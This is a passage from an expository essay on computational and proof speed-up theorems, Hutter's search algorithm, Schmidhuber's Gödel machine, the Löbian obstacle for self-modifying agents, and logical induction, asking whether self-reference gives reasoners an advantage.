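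To see why, suppose that for some r this happened on only finitely many inputs. On any other input where Q halts, we could compute r of Q's cost and run P up to that limit. If P had not halted by then, it never would. With finitely many corrections, this procedure would list the inputs on which only Q halts, but by assumption no program can list them.

For theories, these inputs are the sentences that only the stronger theory proves. Royer's characterisation, which also uses Blum measures, contains this lemma as the case where A is the set of all theorems of the weaker system, and adds the converse. So Blum's axioms apply to both kinds of speed-up, but proof speed-up comes from the difference between two sets of theorems, while Blum's speed-up comes from a function built so that fast programs cannot compute it.

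Blum's theorem guarantees an improvement on all but finitely many inputs, whereas a new axiom may leave infinitely many proofs as long as before. But the function f in Blum's theorem depends on r. No total computable function has r-speed-up for every r, because one can choose r to outgrow the resource use of any given program for f. By contrast, the speed-up between a single pair of theories, such as PA and PA + Con(PA), can exceed every computable r.

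A closer counterpart of Blum's theorem in logic keeps the set of theorems fixed. Let P be any program that halts exactly on the theorems of PA, and let g be a computable function. For each n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence σₙ that PA proves equivalent to "P does not halt on σₙ within g(n) steps". As with Solovay's sentence Φ, an early halt would mean that PA proves both σₙ and ¬σₙ. So if PA is consistent, P takes more than g(n) steps on σₙ, and PA can prove σₙ by tracing the first g(n) steps of the run. A program that accepts every σₙ immediately and runs P on all other sentences then halts on the same sentences as P and is far faster on infinitely many of them.

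This speed-up is effective, since one can write the new program directly from P's code. Van Emde Boas describes a general theorem of this kind by Blum and Marques, which applies to the theorems of most well-known undecidable theories. However, the gain occurs only on infinitely many inputs, not on almost all. Van Emde Boas considers it highly unlikely that any set with Blum's stronger kind of speed-up encodes an interesting theory, and knows of no result showing that one does.

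Decidable theories have a similar weakness. Juris Hartmanis, who later published *On effective speed-up and long proofs of trivial theorems in formal theories* (1976), gave van Emde Boas a short argument in 1974. It starts with a memory limit S that depends on the length of the input. The set A contains each string y#w where y is the code of a machine that, when run on the whole string y#w, either rejects or uses more than a certain fraction of S. This fraction is fixed for each y.

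Suppose the machine with code y accepts exactly the strings in A. It must exceed the limit on every string y#w, because if it accepted within the limit, the string would not be in A, and if it rejected within the limit, the string would be in A. All these strings are therefore in A, and a machine can recognise them by reading only their first few symbols. Adding this test improves the machine, but the new machine has its own code and is slow on the strings that begin with that code.

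A is no more natural than Blum's f, but its difficulty carries over to problems that mathematicians did not invent to demonstrate it. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer showed how to translate questions about machines with exponential memory into questions about regular expressions, which are formulas for patterns in strings. The translation preserves the gap. For every program that decides whether a regular expression with a squaring operation leaves out some string, there are infinitely many expressions on which it needs exponential memory but another program needs very little. Van Emde Boas notes that similar translations exist for many decidable theories, including Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication.

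## Can an agent make itself faster by proving things about its own code?

No algorithm can find every improvement that Blum's theorem guarantees, but an agent can still look for improvements it can prove. Two general search methods find fast programs without changing their own code, so they are the baseline a self-modifying agent would have to improve on.

### Universal search

Leonid Levin's universal search solves inversion problems without using proofs. In an inversion problem, a program receives x and has to find a y with g(y) = x, for some function g that is quick to compute. In factoring, for example, g multiplies numbers and x is the number to factor. The search runs all programs in parallel and checks each output by computing g. A program of l bits gets the fraction 2⁻ˡ of the running time. If it finds and checks a solution in t steps, the whole search takes at most 2ˡ × t steps.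 The factor 2ˡ does not depend on x, so the search is as fast as the best program up to a constant factor, which is already about 10³⁰ for a program of 100 bits.

The method needs a quick way to recognise a correct answer, which many problems lack. Hutter replaces the check with a proof that the program is correct. The algorithm starts from a slow program p\*, or just a formal specification of the function, and runs three processes in parallel on an input x.

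- Process A gets 10% of the time. It lists all proofs in a formal system and looks for conclusions of the form "p computes the same function as p\*, and takes at most t(y) steps on every input y". It puts each such pair of p and t on a list.
- Process B gets another 10%. It computes t(x) for the pairs on the list and keeps track of the program with the smallest value.
- Process C gets the remaining 80%. It runs the best program so far for 1 step, then restarts with a limit of 2 steps, then 4, then 8, until a program finishes.

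For every provably correct p with a provable time bound t, the total time is at most 5·t(x) + d·τ(x) + c, where τ(x) is the time needed to compute t(x), and d and c depend on p but not on x. The 5 comes from process C. Its last limit is at most 2t(x), and its limits add up to less than twice the last one, so it takes at most 4t(x) steps. Since it gets 80% of the time, it contributes at most 4t(x)/0.8 = 5t(x) to the total.

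### How large the constants are

Hutter gives d as 40 × 2^(l(p) + l(t)), where l(p) and l(t) are the lengths of the two programs in bits. He gives c as 40 × 2^(q + 1) × kq², where q is the length of the proof in bits and k is an unknown constant. If p has 1,000 bits, t has 100, and the proof has 10,000 (about half a page of text), then d is about 5 × 10³³², and c is about 10³⁰²⁰ if k is 1.

A computer running at 10¹⁸ steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10³⁵ steps by now. For c to stay below that, the proof could have at most 98 bits, or a dozen characters. Process A does not depend on x, so a user who runs the algorithm on many inputs has to perform the c steps only once, but even that is infeasible.

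Improving the factor of 5 makes little difference because the additive constant remains. Hutter's paper reduces the factor to just above 4, and *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* reports, citing a personal communication from Hutter, that it can be brought arbitrarily close to 1.

### Why Blum's theorem still holds

Hutter's bound covers only programs with a correctness proof, and Blum's faster programs lack one. Let M be Hutter's algorithm for the function f that Blum's theorem gives when the speed-up function is r(x) = 2ˣ. Some program p computes f in at most log₂ of M's running time on all sufficiently large inputs. If M's proof system could prove p correct, Hutter's bound would apply with p's own running time as the time bound, so M would be slower than p by at most a constant factor plus an additive constant. This contradicts the exponential gap between their running times.

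Hutter also shows that a provably correct program can be fast without being long. Applying M to the shortest program provably equivalent to p\* adds only a fixed number of instructions, and the result satisfies the same time bound. For functions with Blum speed-up, by contrast, the size of the faster programs can exceed every computable bound.

Hutter credits van Emde Boas with pointing out that M can't be proved correct in the formal system it searches for proofs. M is correct only if the proofs that process A finds have true conclusions. A proof of M's correctness within the system would show that the system is consistent, and the second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof. M therefore never appears on its own list. The missing proof doesn't affect M, whose code is fixed, but a machine designed to replace its own proof search needs this kind of proof.

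### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a machine that can rewrite all of its software, including its proof search. The initial program p has a part that interacts with the environment and a part that searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe:

- how each instruction changes the state of the hardware,
- the full text of the initial program p,
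- the rewards and costs of inputs, actions and computing time,
- any assumptions about the environment,
- the ordinary mathematics of numbers, strings and probabilities,
- the utility function u, for example the expected total reward over the machine's remaining lifetime.

The axioms about p are part of p, which the recursion theorem makes possible. The machine can also read its memory and add what it finds as a theorem, so it does not have to derive its present state from its initial one. An example of such a theorem is "bits 6 to 9 contained 1001 at time 7,775,555". Some memory cells change when the machine reads them, so a fixed routine first checks whether a stable reading is possible.

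The initial searcher is a variant of Levin's. It runs programs that write proofs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, and gives each technique w a share of time proportional to a preassigned probability P(w). A short technique can write a very long proof, so the searcher may reach such a proof much sooner than a search that tries proofs in order of length. If w would find a proof in t steps, the searcher needs at most about t/P(w) steps. This is optimal up to a constant, but the constant is again large. For a technique of 50 instructions, each chosen from 32 equally likely ones, 1/P(w) is 2²⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁷⁵.

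While it searches for proofs, the machine varies a program called switchprog, which can rewrite any part of p. It runs switchprog only after proving a target theorem, which states that switching to switchprog at time t₁ yields higher utility than continuing with p. The machine only needs to prove which utility is larger, not calculate either one.

Some target theorems may be easy to prove. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine starts with a policy of Hutter's that examines an enormous number of proofs before taking its first action. The environment contains a lever that gives the highest possible reward each time it is pressed. A short proof then shows that the machine should abandon that search and start pressing the lever.

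### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem gives a specific sense in which it is optimal for a machine to rewrite itself at the first provable improvement rather than wait for a better one. If the axioms are consistent, running the switchprog in a proved target theorem has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce another switchprog.

The proof is short. The alternative in the target theorem is to keep running p, which would keep searching. The utility of this alternative therefore already includes the value of every rewrite p would later find. If waiting for a better rewrite had the higher utility, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not prove it.

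Suppose a machine with 1,000 hours left earns one unit of reward per hour. It has found rewrite A, which doubles this rate for the rest of its life, and the unchanged searcher would need another 600 hours to find rewrite B, which triples the original rate. Switching to A yields 2,000 units, while waiting for B yields 600 + 3 × 400 = 1,800. A is globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense, although B is the better program. The theorem compares a rewrite only with leaving the machine unchanged, not with programs that the searcher would never find or whose advantage it could never prove.

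The theorem assumes the axioms are consistent, but a consistent theory can prove false sentences, as PA + ¬Con(PA) does. Consistency is enough if a finite computation could settle which utility is higher, because the axioms would then also prove the negation of any false target theorem. For other comparisons, such as expected rewards over an unlimited future, the theorem needs the stronger assumption that the axioms prove only true target theorems.

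Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine also ignores every improvement it cannot prove. These include the faster programs in Blum's theorem. A rewrite also cannot shorten the search that finds it. Unlike Hutter's algorithm, a Gödel machine can remove the constants in its later searches, but the original searcher has to find the first rewrite. Schmidhuber leaves open which theorems to add as axioms to make the initial search practical.

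### The Löbian obstacle

To prove that a new proof searcher is an improvement, the machine has to reason about rewrites that the new searcher will approve later, knowing only that each will come with a proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this problem in 2013. According to the announcement *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

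In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares study the problem using a simpler agent, which has a default action for each observation. An untrusted component may suggest another action, together with a proof in a theory T that this action has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. If T proves only truths, the agent's expected utility is never lower than it would be with the default action.

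Now suppose the suggested action is to build a successor of the same design, which also uses T. Assume T proves that the successor's default is at least as good as the present agent's. The agent can then try to reason as follows.

1. By the successor's code, after any observation the successor either takes its default action or has a T proof that its action is at least as good as the default.
2. If it takes the default action, it does exactly as well as the default.
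3. If it has a T proof that its action is at least as good, then its action is at least as good.
4. So the successor does at least as well as its default, and therefore at least as well as the present agent's default.

Step 3 fails inside T. It requires T to prove □φ → φ for every action and observation, where φ is the sentence that the action is at least as good as the default after that observation. By Löb's theorem, T proves these implications only if it proves every such φ. T would therefore have to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, so that the default is the worst policy available. The agent's designers used step 3 when they trusted T, but the agent cannot repeat their argument.

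The reflection rule does not help here, because the agent has to approve the successor before it knows which sentences the successor will prove.

### A reason not to remove the obstacle

T becomes inconsistent if it is given an axiom scheme stating that T's own proofs have true conclusions. Fallenstein and Soares describe what an agent could do with such an axiom scheme. The agent wants someone to press a button at some time, no matter when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. If that proof's conclusion is true, as the axiom scheme states, the button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that it can safely wait. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

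Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ZFC without the additional axiom cannot complete the argument, so it presses the button by default. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the Löbian obstacle must not reintroduce the paradox. They also report that the paradox reappears in almost the same form in a system by Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities instead of proofs.

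### What trust would save

T can often verify the successor without trusting it by checking one observation at a time. For a given observation, T can trace the successor's computation, establish which action it takes, and copy the proof the successor found. The copy is an ordinary T proof, so step 3 is unnecessary. If there are finitely many possible observations, T can do this for each one and reach the same conclusion as the blocked argument.

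The drawback is that the agent has to do all of the successor's thinking in advance. For one 30-bit observation, it has to trace about a billion runs, and for two in succession, about 10¹⁸. Most of this work concerns situations that will never arise, and an agent able to do it would have little reason to build a faster successor. The method also fails if the future has no fixed end, because the list of cases is then infinite. It fails too if the successor is an exact copy that faces the same decision, because the trace would have to contain itself.

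The general argument would replace all these traces with a few lines. Similarly, PA proves the finite consistency statement Con(n) for each n separately but not for all n at once. So for a finite set of observations, the agent loses a shorter proof because of the Löbian obstacle, but it may still be able to prove the conclusion.

### Trusting a weaker successor

The simplest way round the obstacle uses a series of theories. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses plain ZFC and cannot approve another by this argument. Starting with a later theory in the series allows more rewrites, but the designers have to fix a limit in advance and trust a stronger theory at the start.

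Another way to weaken the successor is to have it accept only proofs of at most n symbols. By Pudlák's argument for finite consistency, PA can prove, in a number of symbols polynomial in n, that all proofs within that limit have true conclusions. An agent could therefore approve a successor whose limit is sufficiently far below its own. If the polynomial were n², an agent with a limit of 10¹² symbols could approve a successor with a limit of about a million, which could approve one with a limit of about a thousand. With a theory for which the length of the proof is proportional to n, the limit would shrink only by a constant factor each time. Whether an agent could approve a successor with almost the same limit depends on how briefly a theory can prove its own finite consistency, which is an open question.

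Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories that lets an agent justify rewrites indefinitely. All of the theories prove only truths, and each proves that the next is right whenever the next proves a statement of the form "for every number m, ψ(k, m)", where a program can check each instance of ψ. For example, ψ could be "up to time m, the AI does not destroy the world". Each theory still proves something that the next cannot, namely the next one's consistency, but the agent never reaches a last theory because the sequence is infinite. The agent can trust its successors only about statements of this form. Fallenstein and Soares show that a comparison of total rewards can take this form if the rewards are computable, rational numbers and the agent discounts later ones so that the total is finite.

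### The obstacle for the Gödel machine

A Gödel machine cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent, so it has trouble justifying a switch to another Gödel machine with the same axioms. Fallenstein and Soares argue that it also has trouble evaluating the option of leaving its code unchanged. As far as the machine can prove, its axioms might be inconsistent, in which case the unchanged machine might later find a proof justifying any rewrite and happen to choose the best one. The machine therefore cannot prove that rewriting its code now is strictly better than leaving it alone.

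This argument does not hold in general. In the lever example, pressing gives the highest possible reward at every step, and the machine can never recover a reward it loses by waiting. It can prove that switching now is better than anything the unchanged machine might do later, whether or not its axioms are consistent. The obstacle applies to rewrites whose advantage depends on what the unchanged machine would go on to prove.

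Improvements to the proof searcher are usually of this kind. Schmidhuber suggests that the machine might easily prove the benefit of making one of the searcher's subroutines twice as fast. The machine can prove that both versions find the same proofs and that the new one finds them sooner. But finding the same rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good, and the machine cannot assume they are without trusting its own axioms.

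Designers could relax the test and let the machine accept any new subroutine that provably gives the same outputs in less time. Such a proof requires no trust in the machine's future conclusions, and process A in Hutter's algorithm uses essentially this test. The designers would then have to judge that faster is better. The machine would also be limited to changes that preserve its outputs, which excludes a searcher that tries more promising proofs first.

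### Changing the logic

Löb's theorem needs the three derivability conditions and the diagonal lemma, so another option is to give the agent a logic in which one of them fails. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies this idea to logics of knowledge and belief, where □φ means that an agent knows or believes φ. In these logics, the counterparts of D1, D2 and D3 are called necessitation, axiom K and axiom 4. The standard logics S4 and S5 for knowledge, KD45 for belief, and a combined logic by Kraus and Lehmann contain all three. According to the paper, adding reflective sentences, which refer to the agent's own knowledge or belief, makes all four logics inconsistent.

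S4 and S5 include the principle that whatever the agent knows is true, □φ → φ, so every φ is provable by Löb's theorem. KD45 doesn't include this principle, because beliefs can be false, but it assumes that the agent does not believe a contradiction. That assumption is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, so ⊥ is provable by Löb's theorem.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* proposes two replacements, LSED^R and LSED^S, and presents them as defensible models of human-like knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. Any logic of knowledge that allows a sentence D equivalent to "the agent does not know D" must restrict either necessitation, the rule that the agent knows whatever the logic proves, or the principle that what the agent knows is true. Suppose it restricts neither. If the agent knew D, then D would be true and the agent would not know it, so the agent does not know D. This proves D, so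 by necessitation the agent knows D, which is a contradiction. The derivation uses neither axiom K nor axiom 4. A self-modifying agent uses both the rule and the principle when it relies on a successor's proofs.

### Replacing proof with probability

An agent that only assigns a high probability to its successor's conclusions may not need □φ → φ at all. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve similar successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations.

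These results depend on strong assumptions. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a technical note on one of the theorems, shows that an agent with an error of ε in its knowledge of which action its future self will find best can establish only that no self-modification is better than keeping its code by more than ε. For the guarantee to become exact, the error must shrink to zero as the agent learns, uniformly over the observations that self-modification might lead to. An agent with limited computing time does not automatically satisfy this assumption, because working out its future self's best action may take as long as it will take the future self.

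### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences before it has proofs of them. Each day a deductive process, such as a program that lists the theorems of PA, supplies more theorems, and the reasoner revises its probabilities. The probability of φ is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if φ is true. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

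This condition makes the reasoner recognise theorems before their proofs are found. A program can sometimes quickly write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on whose proofs are extremely long. If the price of φₙ on day n were below 0.99 for infinitely many n, a trader could buy those tickets and gain at least 0.01 on each when the corresponding theorem was proved. No trader can make unlimited profits like this, so the price of φₙ on day n must approach 1.

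The finite consistency statements Con(f(n)) are such a sequence if PA is consistent and f is an increasing function that is easy to write down. Their PA proofs are very long, but on day n a logical inductor gives Con(f(n)) a probability that approaches 1 as n grows, so it comes to trust PA up to any such length without a new axiom. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this trust as finitary and slightly weaker than the deductive principle. The probability of the full statement Con(PA) converges to a value below 1. The result also concerns probabilities, not proofs, and it gives no day by which the probability of Con(f(n)) will exceed a given threshold such as 0.99.

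A logical inductor also trusts its own future probabilities. Let f(n) now be a day later than n. Roughly, the self-trust theorem shows that the inductor's probability for φₙ on day n, conditional on its giving φₙ a probability above p on day f(n), is at least about p. For example, if it now gives probability 0.5 to the claim that its later probability for φₙ will exceed 0.9, it must give probability at least about 0.45 to that claim and φₙ both being true. Any shortfall from these bounds vanishes as n grows, but the theorem does not give a rate.

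The theorem blurs the threshold p slightly, so the inductor has only limited-precision access to its later probabilities. With a sharp threshold, the inductor could not defer to its later self about a sentence equivalent to "on day f(n), the probability of this sentence will be at most 0.9", because if it learned that the later probability would exceed 0.9, it would know that the sentence is false. With a blurred threshold, the later probability can stay so close to 0.9 that the inductor cannot tell whether it exceeds 0.9.

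Self-trust lets the inductor rely on a later conclusion without first working out what that conclusion will be, which is part of what the Löbian obstacle prevents a proof-based agent from doing. But the later self in the theorem is the same algorithm after more days of computation. The theorem does not cover a successor with different code, so it does not by itself justify rewriting the code.

The inductor can recognize theorems early without referring to itself. The argument about the trader works for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down quickly, whether they concern prime numbers, a program's outputs or PA's proofs. Self-trust does require self-reference, since it concerns sentences about the inductor's own prices. Arithmetic can express these sentences because the inductor is a program. *Logical Induction* proves self-trust by applying its general theorems about learning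 provable patterns to these sentences, without a separate mechanism for introspection.

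## Do these speed-ups set self-referential agents apart?

A logical inductor recognises theorems early without referring to itself. Schmidhuber makes a much stronger claim for the Gödel machine, that total self-reference is "precisely the reason" it is an optimal general problem solver. He calls the machine "conscious", in quotation marks, because it can inspect and modify all of its own code. If this ability makes the machine optimal, then consciousness in this sense is useful. Schmidhuber offers this as a technical justification of consciousness, which in his view nobody had yet shown to help solve problems.

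Schmidhuber argues by comparing the Gödel machine with two of Hutter's designs that have fixed proof searchers: a general search algorithm and an agent called AIXI(t,l). Before it acts, AIXI(t,l) examines all proofs of up to L bits, which takes time proportional to L × 2ᴸ. For L = 1,000, that is roughly 10³⁰⁴ steps. Neither design can remove such overhead, because neither can change its searcher. A Gödel machine can change its searcher if it proves that the change is an improvement.

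Schmidhuber also lists advantages of the Gödel machine that do not depend on self-reference, since a fixed searcher could have them too. Hutter's algorithm looks for programs that are correct on every input, even if the user cares about only one, while the Gödel machine proves only what is relevant to its goal. The Gödel machine also accepts any formal utility function.

### Marchal's Löbian machines

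Marchal treats Löbian machines as a distinct class. In his terminology, a machine believes whatever it asserts, and a Löbian machine believes the basic laws of its own beliefs, including Löb's theorem. He calls these machines modest, a word he credits to Parikh, because they believe "if I believe φ, then φ" only when they already believe φ.

Marchal gives the example of an anxious student whose teacher says that he will pass his exams if he believes he will. The student trusts the teacher, so he believes □s → s, where s is "I will pass". If he reasons like a Löbian machine, Löb's theorem leads him to believe s, and if the teacher was right, he passes. Marchal compares this to a placebo.

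The class of Löbian machines is mathematically well defined. In 1976 Solovay found two modal logics, G and G\*, that describe it. G contains exactly the general principles about PA's provability that PA can prove, and G\* contains exactly those that are true. Both are decidable. The principles □φ → φ and ¬□⊥ are in G\* but not in G, so they are true of PA but PA can't prove them in general. Löbian machines therefore share a kind of self-knowledge whose limits are known precisely, but their definition sets no conditions on proof length or running time.

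Marchal's 2004 paper also defines a machine as betting on φ if it believes φ and does not believe ¬φ. Such a bet adds no axiom, so it cannot shorten a proof, and the paper does not claim that it does.

In a later mailing-list message, Marchal (2012) makes the connection to speed, writing that betting on self-consistency, and variants of the idea, "shorten the proofs and speed the computations". The machine fails to prove its own consistency, conjectures that it is consistent, and bets on this by adding it as a new axiom about the old theory only. Marchal says that infinitely many proofs can then become arbitrarily shorter. This is the speed-up of PA + Con(PA) over PA, and he refers to Gödel for the proof.

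The claim about computation has less support. Marchal says that universal machines, which can run any program they receive, can be sped up by any amount on all but finitely many inputs. This is false for running time on a Turing machine. Some programs consist of n harmless instructions followed by "stop". A universal machine can check for this pattern and halt in a number of steps proportional to n. No universal machine can do much better, because it has to pass over the other instructions to check that the last one isn't an endless loop. So there are infinitely many inputs on which such a machine can be sped up only by a constant factor. The theorem of Blum and Marques guarantees large speed-ups on infinitely many inputs, which is weaker than Marchal's claim.

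### Speed-up without self-reference

A speed-up would set self-referential agents apart if every self-referential system gained from it, no other system gained as much, and the gain came from the self-reference rather than from something added alongside it.

The speed-up from new axioms does not meet these conditions, because it also occurs in theories that cannot express anything about proofs. One example is first-order logic with a single relation symbol, read as "x is linked to y", and no axioms about it. This theory has no numbers, codes or provability predicate. Let α be "something is linked to itself". No algorithm can decide what follows from ¬α, because such an algorithm would also decide the theory of graphs, which is undecidable. By Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem, adding α therefore shortens the proofs of some logical truths, and no computable function bounds how much shorter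 they become.

Con(PA), the sentence stating that PA is consistent, is about PA's own proofs. PA can already express this sentence, but expressing it does not shorten any proofs. The speed-up requires adding it to PA as a new axiom.

Blum's theorem does not distinguish between kinds of agent either, because the self-reference is in the problem, not in the agent that solves it. If a function has an optimal program, an agent cannot beat that program even if it knows its own code completely.

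### Strength and self-knowledge

PA shortens some proofs of theorems of Robinson arithmetic (Q) by more than any computable function can bound. PA is Löbian and Q is not, but the speed-up comes from PA's added strength, not from what it can prove about its own proofs.

Marchal describes a difference in self-knowledge between Q and PA. Some sentences p have the form "there is a number n such that P(n)", where a program can check P(n) for each n. Q proves every true sentence of this form by checking the right number, so p → □p is true of Q for every such p. PA also proves p → □p about its own provability, and Marchal says that such a machine knows it is universal.

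But PA can shorten proofs without using this knowledge. Let Eₙ again be the sentence "there is a number equal to an exponential tower of 2ⁿ twos". PA's proof of Eₙ doesn't mention provability. It uses ordinary induction to show that towers of every height exist, so its length is at most proportional to n. Any proof of Eₙ in Q has length at least proportional to 2ⁿ, because this lower bound holds even for a stronger theory. For n = 100, the two bounds are multiples of 100 and of about 10³⁰.

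The speed-up also occurs when both theories are Löbian, meaning that they prove the basic laws of their own provability. The weak theory with induction for bounded formulas and an axiom that 2ˣ always exists is already Löbian. PA properly extends this theory, so PA shortens some of the weaker theory's proofs by more than any computable function can bound. Since both theories are Löbian, that property cannot explain the difference between them.

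### What the reflection rule uses

The reflection rule is the best candidate for a speed-up that comes from self-reference. It adds no theorems to a sound system, so its speed-up can't come from proving more theorems. It also uses a Löbian law. In Solovay's proof of □Φ, the case where Φ is true requires PA to prove Φ → □Φ. Q does not prove laws of this kind about itself, so it cannot carry out the argument.

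Parikh's theorem applies to every sound extension of PA with mechanically checkable axioms, so all of these systems gain from adding the rule. But the rule does not help every Löbian system, since it makes PA + ¬Con(PA) inconsistent.

Restricting the rule to a part of PA that PA can prove reliable shows how much of the saving comes from self-knowledge. Andrzej Mostowski's 1952 theorem states that PA proves the consistency of each finite set of its axioms. For any fixed finite set S of these axioms and any φ, the same method gives a PA proof of "if S proves φ, then φ" whose length is polynomial in the length of φ. If a reasoner may infer φ only after proving that S proves φ, it could replace each use of this rule with the PA proof, so the rule saves at most a polynomial amount. The enormous savings need the rule for the whole of PA. PA's self-knowledge provides the short proof of □Φ, but the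 step to Φ also requires assuming that PA is reliable, which PA cannot prove.

*Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) argues that PA can prove more about its own consistency than logicians usually allow. No single finite set of PA's axioms is enough to prove the consistency of every finite fragment, but PA as a whole has a proof for each one. According to the paper, a consistency proof of this kind can be formalised in PA, and Gödel's second theorem does not rule it out. Even on this view, PA does not prove the single sentence Con(PA), so it lacks the short proofs that adding Con(PA) as an axiom provides.

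The trusted system does not have to be the reasoner's own either. Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB) proves the same statements about sets as ZF. Suppose a reasoner that uses ZF may infer a statement about sets after proving that GB proves it. ZF has a sentence like Φ, with a short ZF proof that ZF proves it. Because GB contains ZF, there is also a short ZF proof that GB proves the sentence, so the rule about GB gives the sentence just as quickly. If ZF's theorems about provability are true, this rule adds no theorems. Although GB is arguably ZF in another form, the reasoner can use the rule without knowing this. It only needs to trust GB and have a short proof that GB proves the sentence.

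### What a Gödel machine gains from describing itself

Self-description does improve some of a Gödel machine's choices. The machine in the earlier example has 1,000 hours left and earns one unit of reward per hour. It can switch to rewrite A, which doubles that rate, or wait for rewrite B, which triples it. If this time A deletes the proof searcher and B is only 200 hours away, switching to A earns 2,000 units, and waiting for B earns 200 + 3 × 800 = 2,600.

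If the machine's axioms describe its searcher and prove only true target theorems, it cannot prove that A is better than continuing, so it waits. If its axioms leave out the searcher, it compares A with earning one unit per hour for the rest of its life, and switches, which in this example earns it 600 units less than waiting would.

A simpler design can do better here. Suppose the designers forbid any rewrite that deletes the searcher, and A has a version that keeps it. A machine with no description of its searcher can then install this version at once and B after 200 hours, for a total of 2 × 200 + 3 × 800 = 2,800 units. A Gödel machine could also make the same rewrites if it found the proofs, but the simpler design requires no self-description. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, however, depends on self-description because the machine has to compare each rewrite with its own future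 search.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that for some environments and utility functions, a Gödel machine can never prove a target theorem, and so gains nothing. In the simplest case, every action earns the same reward, so no rewrite is better than the present code. The machine's main advantage over Hutter's designs is that it can replace its own searcher, but this often requires trusting its future proofs, and Löb's theorem makes that trust hard to justify.

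### A uniform source of new axioms

A defender of self-reference could accept that adding any undecided axiom shortens proofs, but argue that a system can use self-reference to choose which axioms to add. A reasoner can write down Con(T) for any theory T that it uses, but it has no basis in ZFC for choosing between the continuum hypothesis and its negation.

Staged consistency axioms support this reply to some extent. If PA is sound, every finite stage is sound too, and each stage shortens proofs again. Adding ¬Con(T) at each stage instead shortens proofs only once, because PA + ¬Con(PA) already proves its own inconsistency, so a second such axiom adds nothing. A Löbian system T can also prove that if T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T), and therefore that Con(T), if true, would be a new axiom. Q cannot prove this about itself.

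But writing down Con(T) only takes text processing, which a separate program can do even for a theory like Q that proves little about its own proofs. Con(Q) is true and Q does not prove it, so no computable function bounds how much adding Con(Q) as an axiom shortens Q's proofs.

The procedure's result also depends on the starting theory. The procedure makes PA + ¬Con(PA) inconsistent at the first step. To continue past all the finite stages, a reasoner needs a program that describes an ordering of further stages in which every stage rests on earlier ones. No algorithm can decide whether a given program describes such an ordering. Self-reference therefore lets a sound reasoner keep adding true axioms, but it does not show that the reasoner is sound or how far the process can safely go.

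It is also unclear how useful these axioms are outside logic. The clearest speed-ups are for finite consistency statements, which few people want to prove for their own sake. *Gödel Incompleteness Revisited* suggests a link between consistency and Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Such a link would help explain what a consistency axiom adds to a theory and could lead to new combinatorial results.

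### Speed and experience

None of these theorems is about experience. Schmidhuber defines consciousness as a program's access to its own code and its ability to change that code. With this definition he can argue that consciousness is useful, but his argument doesn't establish whether a Gödel machine experiences anything. Access to its own code also doesn't give the machine full self-knowledge, because it can read all its axioms and still be unable to prove them consistent.

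Marchal does make a claim about experience, but his argument does not use faster proofs. He represents the first-person point of view by defining knowing φ as believing φ when φ is true, and he describes sensations using truths that a Löbian machine cannot prove or communicate. This account assumes that a person would notice no change if a digital copy at some level of detail replaced the relevant parts of the body. Marchal treats this assumption as a working hypothesis and says that it cannot be proved.

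Manuel Blum, who proved the speed-up theorem, later worked on consciousness with Lenore Blum. *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (Blum and Blum, 2024) defines a Conscious Turing Machine with about 17 million parallel processors. The processors compete to put one small piece of information in a short-term memory, which broadcasts it to all of them. For example, if someone at a party cannot remember an acquaintance's name, broadcasting the question may prompt one processor to supply where the two met and another to supply the first letter, until the name appears an hour later. The machine also builds models of its inner and outer worlds and develops an internal language to label what is in them.

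The definition of this machine does not use the speed-up theorem, provability or proofs about the machine's own code. Blum and Blum attribute the machine's feeling of consciousness to its internal structure, and explicitly not to its computing power or its input-output map. They say that a simulation that changes the key structures will not, in general, have the same experience. Blum's theorem guarantees only that the faster program computes the same function, so on their account the faster program could lack the experience of the one it replaces.

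## Do the results carry over to AI systems that monitor themselves?

Automatic theorem provers are the real systems closest to the reasoners in the theorems. They work in a fixed formal theory and follow explicit rules, and some have a reflection rule. Language models can also save work by monitoring themselves, but they meet almost none of the theorems' assumptions.

### Reflection in theorem provers

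Many provers, like Lean, send every proof through a small kernel. Users can write procedures that handle a whole class of problems, but the kernel still carries out each basic step. With reflection, a user proves once that a procedure yields only provable sentences, and the prover then accepts the procedure's results without carrying out those steps.

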